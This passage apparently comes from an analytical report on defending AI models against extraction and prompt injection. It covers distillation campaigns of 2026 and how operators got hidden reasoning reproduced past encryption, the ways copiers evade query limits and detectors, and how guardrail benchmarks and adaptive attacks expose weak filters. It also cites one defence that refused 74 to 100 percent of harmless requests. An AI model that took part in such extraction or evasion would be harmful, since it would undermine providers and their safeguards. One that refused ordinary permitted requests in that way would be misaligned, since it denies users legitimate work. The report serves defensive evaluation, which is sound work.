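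The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of zeros and ones. For each of many random strings, you learn whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even, but some of these answers are wrong. Ordinary algebra would reveal the secret if all the answers were right, but cryptographers know of no fast method that works despite the errors. Karchmer assumes that even algorithms with subexponential running time, which is far more than is practical, can't find the secret.

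The theorem is a good reason to distrust any vendor who claims that query analysis alone can guarantee protection for every kind of model. But it is about small decision trees, so it doesn't prove that copying a language model is undetectable. It also doesn't rule out defences that use other evidence, such as payment details, or that change the model's answers.

### Less detail and fewer queries

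Providers can also make each answer less useful for copying. Hiding probabilities seems to work well against parameter recovery, since Tramèr and colleagues found that it increased the number of queries needed a hundredfold. Carlini and colleagues could still recover scores without any probabilities, but their best method needed about 15 times as many queries per score. They estimated that forbidding customers from using logit bias and viewing probabilities in the same request would make their attack ten times more expensive. Removing logit bias altogether would stop it, but honest developers use that setting to control what a model writes.

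Hiding probabilities does much less to prevent imitation. Juuti and colleagues found that a copy of an image classifier agreed with the original about as often when the attacker saw only labels as when the attacker also saw probabilities. A language model's written answer is the equivalent of the label, and every customer needs it. A provider can still hide the reasoning trace, but then an employee who wants to know why the assistant recommended a payment has less to check.

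Query limits are another basic safeguard. RAND's *Model Extraction* warns that without them, an attacker can collect thousands of answers and train a copy for a fraction of the original cost. But a limit low enough to prevent this would also stop ordinary work. The measurements Khilar cites involved 3,000 answers, which 300 employees would generate in a day if each asked ten questions.

Per-account limits also encourage attackers to open more accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that enforcing a limit across accounts requires a shared record of everyone's queries, which poses serious privacy risks. Limits can still help other defences. An attacker can avoid Khilar's timing test by changing how the accounts are used, but doing so cut the campaign's throughput to 55–61% of normal when quotas were tight and the attacker could run few requests at once.

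### Watermarks that survive in a copy

A provider can also try to prove afterwards that someone copied its model. It adds a subtle statistical pattern, called a watermark or fingerprint, to its answers and hopes that a model trained on them will reproduce the pattern.

For instance, the provider could secretly divide common words into two groups and make its model slightly favour one of them. Suppose unrelated models use words from the favoured group 50% of the time and the suspected copy uses them 52% of the time. If word choices were independent, a sample of about 10,000 words from the copy would make that difference four times the standard error, which would be strong statistical evidence. If the rival had mixed in other training data and reduced the difference to one percentage point, the provider would need about 40,000 words.

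TDWI's *What Is Model Stealing* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to remove or dilute such a pattern and that finding it may not be enough for legal action. Honest customers also publish marked answers, so another company could pick up the pattern from public web pages without querying the provider's model. The provider also needs access to the suspected copy, which a rival may use only internally.

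Honest users may not notice if the provider only slightly favours the chosen words, but a strong preference can make the writing less natural. The provider can't add a pattern to content that has only one correct form, such as a bank account number.

### Answers that make poor training data

Another defence changes the answers so that a model trained on them performs badly. For a classifier, the provider can distort the probabilities but leave the most likely label unchanged. Honest users who need only the label are unaffected, but *D-ADD* points out that an attacker can also ignore the probabilities and train on the label alone, so the distortion offers almost no protection.

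Stronger protection requires changing something customers use. Juuti and colleagues suggest that, after PRADA raises an alarm, the model could return its second- or third-ranked prediction as if it were the first. This would damage the attacker's copy, but an honest user who triggered a false alarm would get wrong answers without warning. In their traffic-sign example, a self-driving car could misidentify the sign it is approaching.

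*Model Privacy* (2025) analyses this trade-off between protection and usefulness mathematically. The provider of a language model would have to change its answers in ways that make them less useful for training another model without reducing their usefulness to readers as much. It could shorten explanations, for example, since an employee may need only the amount and due date of an invoice. But a customer who is learning accounting, or checking the assistant's work, needs the same explanation that a rival wants to collect.

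If the provider changes everyone's answers, it makes the service worse for all honest customers. To change only the answers sent to suspicious accounts, it again needs a detector that can tell a rival extracting the model from an insurer with 50,000 claims to summarise.

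## How model providers fought large-scale copying in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. By its count, they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The total is far more than the insurer with 50,000 claims would send, but the average is only about 670 exchanges per account. An employee who asked the email assistant ten questions every working day would reach that number in a little over three months.

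The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges with hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. A per-account limit might have caught those accounts, but the others averaged fewer than 600 exchanges.

A campaign against OpenAI that summer was even harder to detect by volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain the reasoning traces that the company hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, sent by 4,000 users, or about four each. OpenAI had noticed low-level activity on 1 July and stopped the campaign on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

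### From linked accounts to a named company

A provider has to trace the linked accounts to a company before it can accuse that company of copying. Anthropic described different evidence for each of the three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence described |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata traced to individual researchers |
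| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, image analysis, later reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Payment methods and timing can link accounts, but an honest company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same links, as Khilar's timing test showed. The content of the requests made copying a more likely explanation. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against set criteria, which produces scores for training another model.

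Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It would be unusual for so many supposedly separate customers to switch at the same time, even though honest customers also try new models.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity on their own services. But it described the evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Its account is still more convincing than OpenAI's. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence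 and wasn't sure that all the activity was related.

Other accusations are less detailed. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, and OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

Banning the accounts one by one achieved little. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Many belonged to proxy services, which buy access to American models and resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also carried ordinary customers' requests, so some of the people behind a suspicious account may have had nothing to do with copying.

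### The US advisory and the doubts about it

The US government took up the accusation in April in a White House memo. The memo alleged coordinated copying through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a much longer warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

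Besides the three companies Anthropic had accused, the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through the providers' own interfaces, cloud services that offer the same models, and aggregators that pass requests to many providers and automatically obscure who sent them. They also bought access through proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

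The agencies recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These signs are useful, but honest bulk users such as the insurer would also show them. The agencies therefore also want model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records, since each may see only part of a campaign. Finally, they recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make them less useful as training data.

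China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. The ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models at the non-profit Ai2, describes distilling from commercial models as a long-standing grey area. Ai2 trained Olmo partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese models. The word "attack" also overstates the legal position. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all classed the activity as a violation of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract.

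Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a month later. R1 first appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights, so learning from it doesn't require a fraudulent account. These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they don't refute the main accusation, which other evidence supports.

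In the advisory, the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not merely a supplement. But scale is a poor guide to importance. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, its exchanges would total about 150 million tokens, while companies train large models on trillions. Still, a small amount of well-chosen material can have a large effect, as in the mathematics test that Khilar cites.

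The public evidence makes it likely that copying helped the accused companies, but it doesn't show how good their models would have been without it. To find out, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the copied material, and only the companies themselves could do that with their actual data.

### Keeping reasoning traces away from copiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both focused their new defences on reasoning traces, which they consider the most valuable training material. Hiding the traces from customers isn't enough. An agent that makes several tool calls needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the provider may send the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request. In the July campaign, operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce this reasoning in readable form without breaking the encryption.

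Both companies have since restricted where protected reasoning can be used. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's rules, which vary by model and account. Customers who opened a developer account after 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protection can't read the reasoning of newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting trace.

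OpenAI adopted similar restrictions for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI discards the reasoning that came after it, and older models can no longer read the reasoning.

Like the limits on an agent's tools, these rules apply to every request, including those that look innocent, so they don't require a detector to infer anyone's purpose.

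Providers use detectors to address copying attempts that the rules still allow. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier may work like the jailbreak defence in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which also has two stages. OpenAI trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning while still explaining their answers, and it runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. The output check includes the arguments of tool calls, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the written answer.

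Both companies also act against whole groups of accounts. OpenAI says it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer. When it confirms a violation, it acts against the entire network and shares identifying details with other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent offenders.

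Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges it reported in February would total only 160 billion tokens. Either copying had grown enormously by October or, perhaps more likely, many of the refused requests came from the proxies' ordinary customers.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives early evidence that copiers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request and adapted to the defence. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. In another test, where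 the attackers tried to obtain the reasoning behind the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI used six models as attackers.

A low attack success rate protects better against copying than against indirect injection. One hostile email that gets through can be enough to steal a document, but one reasoning trace is nearly useless to a rival, who needs thousands or millions. Suppose each attempt has the reported probability of yielding one trace, and a rival wants a million traces. Against the old system, the easier of the two attacks succeeded 54% of the time, so the rival would have needed about 1.9 million attempts. Against the new system, the other attack is easier, with a success rate of 0.9%, so the rival would need about 111 million attempts. That is 60 times as many, a smaller increase than the first attack's fall from 54.0% to 0.2% suggests, but enough to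 make a campaign much more expensive and conspicuous.

This calculation assumes that the remaining successes are scattered, but an average doesn't show whether they are. If most of them came from one reliable method, a rival who discovered it could repeat it. OpenAI also used its own attackers, and people who copy models for a living may think of methods they didn't.

Anthropic's figure is more relevant in one way because it comes from actual traffic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower". But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its count would also have fallen if some copiers had switched to a method it doesn't notice. KultureGeek adds that the drop doesn't prove that copiers have given up or aren't using other providers. No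 independent auditor has checked the result, and Anthropic concedes that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

Neither company's figures cover training on visible answers. The MiniMax campaign, by far the largest of the three Anthropic described, targeted coding and tool use. A provider has to send customers the code and tool calls, so a rival can still collect them through accounts the provider hasn't caught.

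OpenAI's own research suggests that the output customers normally see is valuable for training a rival model. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from the final answers, tool calls and reasoning summaries that customers normally see. After this initial training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After further training by trial and error, it kept its lead only when it could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested, and with less it fell behind the other student. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks. That seems fair for the most demanding tasks, but a rival without any traces could still have trained a capable student.

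Purchased conversations are another gap. A proxy service could store its customers' questions and the model's answers, then sell them to a company that trains models. The provider would have received only real users' questions, with no sign of copying. Anthropic also says that some questions people sent to Moonshot's Kimi models ended up at Claude. Whatever the purpose of that routing, the prompts would have looked natural because people had written them for their own reasons. The rate of reasoning extraction doesn't measure how many such records have been sold, even if that rate falls.

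### What honest customers lose

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its classifier. That is low for a single question, but the risk adds up for an agent that makes many requests. If the rate were 0.1% and the errors were independent, a programming agent that made 100 requests during a task would have about a 9.5% chance ($1 - 0.999^{100}$) of at least one wrongful block. The true rate may be much lower, and the errors probably cluster, for example among developers who ask the model to explain its reasoning so they can check it.

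Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer receives no answer. This makes repeated probing expensive. The charge applies only to filters whose error rate Anthropic says is below 0.1%, but an honest customer blocked by mistake still pays. Refunds for successful complaints would remove most of the unfairness without helping a rival who sends millions of requests.

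The restrictions on edited conversations have already forced some developers to change their software. Anthropic's tighter identity checks instead affect educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters used these routes most. University students and new companies also have less paperwork to offer than established businesses. The checks seem worth the inconvenience, since they make replacement accounts harder to open and happen once instead of at every request.

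Hiding reasoning to prevent copying can also reduce safety by making indirect injection harder for the customer to detect. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see what an agent is doing. He writes that a trace isn't always reliable but is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Before the email assistant sent anything, the company using it might notice from a trace that the model had begun to follow a supplier's hidden instructions, but a summary may leave that out.

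Secretly changing answers is the hardest measure to justify. The US agencies recommend it only for suspected copiers, but the provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a method that changes how a model chooses its words so that its reasoning becomes bad training material. When the original model solved 80% of the problems, models trained on its altered reasoning solved about 45%, compared with 62% for models trained on ordinary reasoning. Most of the altered text read normally, but computer code appeared in the middle of problems about schoolchildren's pocket money. The speaker conceded that a copier could probably filter such material out.

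A customer whose request is blocked knows it and can complain, but one who receives subtly worse answers may blame the model or act on those answers. The agencies report that the copying companies run elaborate quality tests to detect such countermeasures, so a copying company could well discover the change before the insurer does. A provider that alters answers should do so only for accounts it has strong independent reasons to suspect, and in most of those cases it could close the account instead.

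### What a separate product can see

Most of the evidence in these cases lies outside the text that a guardrail product inspects. The table compares the evidence a provider has with what a product could receive at a company that rents a model, and in front of a model that a company runs itself and offers to customers.

| Evidence | Provider | Product at a company that rents a model | Product in front of a company's own model |
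|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity | Has it for direct customers | Only for the company's own users, if supplied | If the company supplies it |
| Links between accounts | Across its whole service | Only among the company's own users | Across the company's customers |
| Network addresses and timing | Has them unless a reseller hides them | Only for the company's own users | If the product sits on the network path |
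| Hidden reasoning and internal activity | Has both | Usually neither | If the company connects them |
| Warnings from other providers | Shared among some large providers | Rarely | Rarely |

The gaps hardly matter to a company that only lets its own staff use a rented model, because a rival would normally open its own accounts instead of using an employee's.

The argument that copying is the provider's problem to detect does not hold if the company sells its email assistant to other businesses but rents the underlying model. A rival can then collect answers by subscribing to the assistant. The provider may see all the requests as coming from one customer, the company, much as it does with an aggregator. Only the company knows which subscribers sent them and who paid. The company also has its own reason to look for copying, because the provider might mistake the combined traffic for a copying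 campaign and restrict its account.

A separate product could do much more for a company that runs its own model, because that company is the provider. Suppose 30 new customers subscribe to its assistant in a week, and each reaches its usage limit on the first day. A product that receives only prompts would have to judge these customers by their prompts alone. If the company also sends a customer identifier and a coded form of the payment details, the product may find that three cards paid for all 30 subscriptions. That wouldn't prove copying, since one group of companies might have bought the subscriptions for its subsidiaries, but it would give the company a good reason to ask who the customers are before raising their limits.

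The product could also keep a history for each linked group, enforce a common limit on it, and compare the group's questions with past honest traffic, as Liu and colleagues do. It could check answers for leaked reasoning, and check the arguments of tool calls if the company's gateway forwards them. Some of the most useful steps don't require buying anything. The company can withhold exact probabilities and reasoning traces, tie any stored reasoning to the customer and conversation that produced it, and verify the identity of large customers by contract.

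Smaller companies have disadvantages that no product removes. They receive fewer requests, so a detector has less legitimate traffic to learn from and takes longer to collect a batch large enough to test. A rival may need only a few thousand answers to imitate a specialised model, and could gather them through one account at the pace of an ordinary customer. Small companies are also less likely to hear from OpenAI or Anthropic when either bans a network of accounts.

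A vendor with many customers could partly make up for this by comparing accounts across them. If the same payment details and timing appeared at ten companies that run their own models, the vendor could warn all ten, as the large providers warn each other. It would first need the companies' permission to combine records about their customers, and it would take on some of the privacy risk that Carlini and colleagues saw in shared query records.

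## Whether buyers can tell which products work

A vendor that learned to recognise copying across its customers would still have to convince buyers that it could. Critics of the market say buyers can't judge such claims, and recent tests of detectors largely support that view.

### Test prompts that resemble the training data

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, checked whether a detector's score on one public benchmark predicts its score on another. Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks: BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu re-ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data to find which outputs an attacker could change.

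The table shows four of the detectors. Recall is measured at the threshold at which each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, while the last column uses the default thresholds.

| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
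| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which was among the worst on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks' rankings of all the detectors were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which casts doubt on its good BIPIA results in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The form of the training material seems to matter more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't. Horizon-Labs had trained on agent-style inputs, and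 Liu found no text copied from the benchmarks in its training data.

False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench too. But a test on ordinary text wouldn't have revealed these false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% from τ-bench. PIGuard flagged a bank's message confirming a password change, and at its default threshold would have interrupted about 60% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

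Many evaluations don't report enough to expose such problems. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), most give one combined score, typically F1, on prompts from the same source as the training data. *Gate AI* (2026) also criticizes undisclosed thresholds, separate tuning for each dataset and inconsistent definitions of an attack, though it then compares its own detector with figures that competitors published. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten open models that screen for harmful content and reports a 57.2% fall in performance on newly written prompts. The paper suggests that benchmark prompts may have leaked into the training data.

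### Vendors that rank their competitors

Alice, which sells a guardrail product, came first in its own comparison of six detectors. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes a test on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. Alice's detector caught 82.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts. Azure's product flagged the fewest harmless prompts, 2.8%, but caught only 27.3% of the attacks. Deepset's detector caught 95.5% of the attacks but flagged 77% of the harmless prompts.

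Alice deserves some credit for publishing both rates for every product. But each pair describes only one threshold, and Azure's recall would probably have been higher at a threshold that allowed as many false alarms as Alice's. Johnston doesn't give the products' settings or the source of the prompts. If Alice drew the prompts from the same kind of material it trains on, its product had the same advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA.

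Alice also advertises a precision of 89%, but the published rates imply that about 35% of its test prompts were attacks. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 13%.

Azure's product did far better in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where the company that ran the test came first. The two tests used different prompts and defined attacks differently, so a buyer can't predict the product's performance from either recall figure.

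*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, compared the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms in early 2025 and avoided ranking Palo Alto's own products. Unit 42 used the same model on all three, set every filter to its strictest level, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before.

| Input filter | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
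|---|---:|---:|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 |

This is more informative than a single score. Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked over 20 times as many harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. Unit 42 also names its datasets. But its counts for Platform 1, 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, don't add up.

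The larger problem for buyers is that they can't use the results to choose between the platforms, because Unit 42 left them unnamed to remain impartial. Unit 42 also left out Palo Alto Networks' own product, so the article recommends the company's products without evidence that they would do better. The test used only single-message attacks.

Buyers can also learn of independent rankings through the winner's marketing. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created from 40 datasets. GuardBench is more credible than a vendor's own test, but it measures the detection of harmful content, which is a poor guide to how well a product detects indirect injection. Palo Alto Networks advertises that the research firm Gartner named it the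 "company to beat" in AI security in June 2026. In a disclaimer on the same page, Gartner says it doesn't advise customers to choose only the highest-rated vendors.

### Who gets the credit for a refusal

A model can refuse an attack without help from the guardrail product in front of it. If a test counts all refusals together, the product gets credit for refusals that came from the model.

In Unit 42's test of output filters, with the input filters switched off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving 14 for the output filter to catch. Platform 1's filter stopped nine of them. A vendor could accurately say that the protected system stopped 96% of the attacks (118 of 123), that the filter stopped 64% of those that got past the model (9 of 14), or that the filter stopped 7% of all the attacks (9 of 123).

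Input filters are harder to assess because they act before the model does. Suppose a company sends its email assistant 100 hostile emails, first with the guardrail off and then with it on:

| Result | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guardrail blocks the email | 0 | 45 |
| Model ignores the instruction | 70 | 35 |
| Attack succeeds | 30 | 20 |

With the guardrail on, 80 of the 100 email attacks fail, and the guardrail blocks 45 of those. But 35 of the blocked emails would have failed anyway, so the guardrail prevents ten of the 30 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the company switched to a weaker model that followed the instructions in 90 of the emails, the same guardrail might prevent about 40 successful attacks.

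Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, showed how much this can distort an evaluation. They placed WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful requests, in front of two open models and sent 100 prompts in each condition. The guardrail replaced anything it blocked with a fixed refusal, so the researchers could count its refusals separately from the model's. Its share depended on what it was able to read:

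- When the harmful request was inside an image, WildGuard received only a harmless placeholder text. It blocked nothing, and its share of the refusals was 0%.
- When it received the disguised text that the attacker had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44. Its share was 41% to 45%.
- When the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 prompts and its share was 99%. A deployed product would never receive that text.

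A results table could describe all three conditions in the same way. In a related test on a single model, two guardrails appeared almost equally good, with refusals in 100 and 91 of 100 cases. The first guardrail could read images and produced 99 of the 100 refusals itself. The second couldn't read images, and all 91 refusals came from the model.

The share of prompts blocked still doesn't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, because the model might have refused those prompts anyway. Comparing attack success with the guardrail on and off is more useful. In the realistic text condition, WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, though one of the four reductions could have been due to chance. When evaluators gave WildGuard the plain request instead, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points.

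This mistake is easy to make because some test software stores the plain request next to the disguised one, or has only one field for both. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in several published tools, but they don't claim it has inflated results across the field.

The comparison must also include harmless requests, since a product can stop every attack by refusing everything. In one test on Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety figure also refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

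### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Schulhoff and Vissers both cite, found that attackers who adapt can overcome defences that look strong on fixed tests. In a 2026 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Deep and colleagues ran an adaptive attacker against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while rule-based filtering of the output held. A detector can also do well under attack, as Anthropic's classifier for weapons questions did. Adaptive testing can therefore distinguish strong defences from weak ones, if researchers report how much effort each attack took.

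A laboratory can publish its test method and results, keep its current attacks secret, and release them once it has switched to new ones. This would make it harder for vendors to train their products on the test, and would address the objection they could raise that publishing test attacks helps attackers.

Vendors could also object that no general test resembles a particular customer's traffic. Liu's results support this, since a detector's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. But the same results are a reason to distrust the scores vendors advertise. Buyers need tests on traffic like their own, with the detector's threshold fixed beforehand. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless material as the test, which made the detectors look slightly better than they would in use.

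The best reply is that an imperfect filter still stops common attacks. Even Vissers, whose company sells a competing kind of product, accepts that text filters may reduce trivial injections. Many senders of hostile emails will use a known method and move on if it fails. A fixed test is a reasonable way to measure protection against these senders, as long as the vendor doesn't present the result as evidence of protection against attackers who keep trying.

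### A useful test for each attack

A test should count whatever the company wants to protect, which is rarely a single prompt. The budgets below are examples. A company should set its own based on what happens after an alarm.

| Attack | Unit to count | Honest traffic | False alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | One agent task | The application's own emails, documents and tool outputs | One interrupted task in 200 |
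| Multi-step attack | One employee over one month | Complete histories, including staff who changed jobs or projects | Two employees in 1,000 investigated each month |
| Model extraction | One customer, with all linked accounts, over a whole campaign | Ordinary customers and bulk users, reported separately | One ordinary customer in 1,000 and one bulk user in 100 wrongly restricted |

For indirect injection, the testers should run every task with and without an attack, and with the guardrail on and off. They should record whether the attacker's goal succeeded and whether the employee got her answer. Models vary from run to run, so each combination needs several repetitions. Liu's method of replaying tool calls makes it easy to produce harmless outputs, even for companies that don't want to give a laboratory their employees' real emails.

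If each task involves reading ten items, a limit of one interruption in 200 tasks means the detector can wrongly flag only about one item in 2,000. Testers could be 95% confident that a product met this limit if it raised no false alarms in about 600 independent harmless tasks.

The test for multi-step attacks would take longer. Testers with ordinary staff accounts would pursue harmful goals over several weeks, retrying after refusals, while the product also monitored consenting employees. Some of those employees, like the finance director's new assistant, should have honest reasons to ask for the same things. The testers would report how many attacks the product stopped before they caused harm, and how many honest people it flagged. To show that it flags no more than two in 1,000 honest people each month, they'd need about 1,500 independent employee-months without a false alarm. Following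 500 people for three months would give 1,500 employee-months, but one person's months resemble each other, so a convincing test would need more people.

To test a product against model extraction, testers should collect the model's answers with the product on and off, train a copy on each set and compare how well the copies perform. If the two copies are almost equally good, the product has failed, even if it closed hundreds of accounts. The testers should also report how much the product raised the cost of the extraction campaign.

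Bulk users need a separate limit on wrongful restrictions because an average across all customers can hide the harm to them. If 1% of customers are bulk users and the product wrongly restricts a tenth of them, that is only 0.1% of all customers, but the insurer with 50,000 claims has a 10% chance of losing its service. This test makes sense only for products that protect a company's own model or a service it sells.

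The organization that runs these tests shouldn't sell guardrails or let vendors decide whether their results are published. It should test each product with its default settings and with settings the vendor chooses, and freeze both before the attacks begin. It should also name the products that fail.

### Laboratories in 2026

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) comes closest to such a test for indirect injection. SecureIQLab, a security testing company, planned to test products on their recommended default settings with automated and manual attacks. It says it pays for the test itself. Two of the 32 scenarios concern indirect injection, and a third plants false information in retrieved documents. Eight check for false alarms, including on security training material and invoice numbers that resemble passwords.

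The plan covers multi-step attacks and model extraction less well. SecureIQLab intends to include some attacks over several turns, but none of the scenarios covers model extraction or a harmful task divided among several accounts. The plan also excludes firewalls built only for agents. The 18 products under consideration include Lakera, Prisma AIRS and Model Armor, but none from Microsoft or AWS.

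SecureIQLab lets a vendor withdraw from a test only for limited reasons, such as the product being outside the test's scope. If it allows a withdrawal after testing, it lists the product as "Tested, not published". Vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, so buyers will probably hear most about the good ones.

SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) claimed that vendors had until then based their promises on self-reported testing. This claim overlooks the tests by Palit and Woods. SecureIQLab planned to publish its results on 20 July 2026, but it's unclear whether they have appeared. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated on 20 November, still listed the laboratory results for products from Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare as pending.

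Independent results can also be unhelpful when many products get the same score. In a related test of 12 cloud services that protect web applications, SecureIQLab found that nine scored 100% against prompt injection, while the lowest scored 35%. Buyers can use this result to identify the weakest product, but not to choose among the top nine. SecureIQLab also left the prompt injection result out of the main score.

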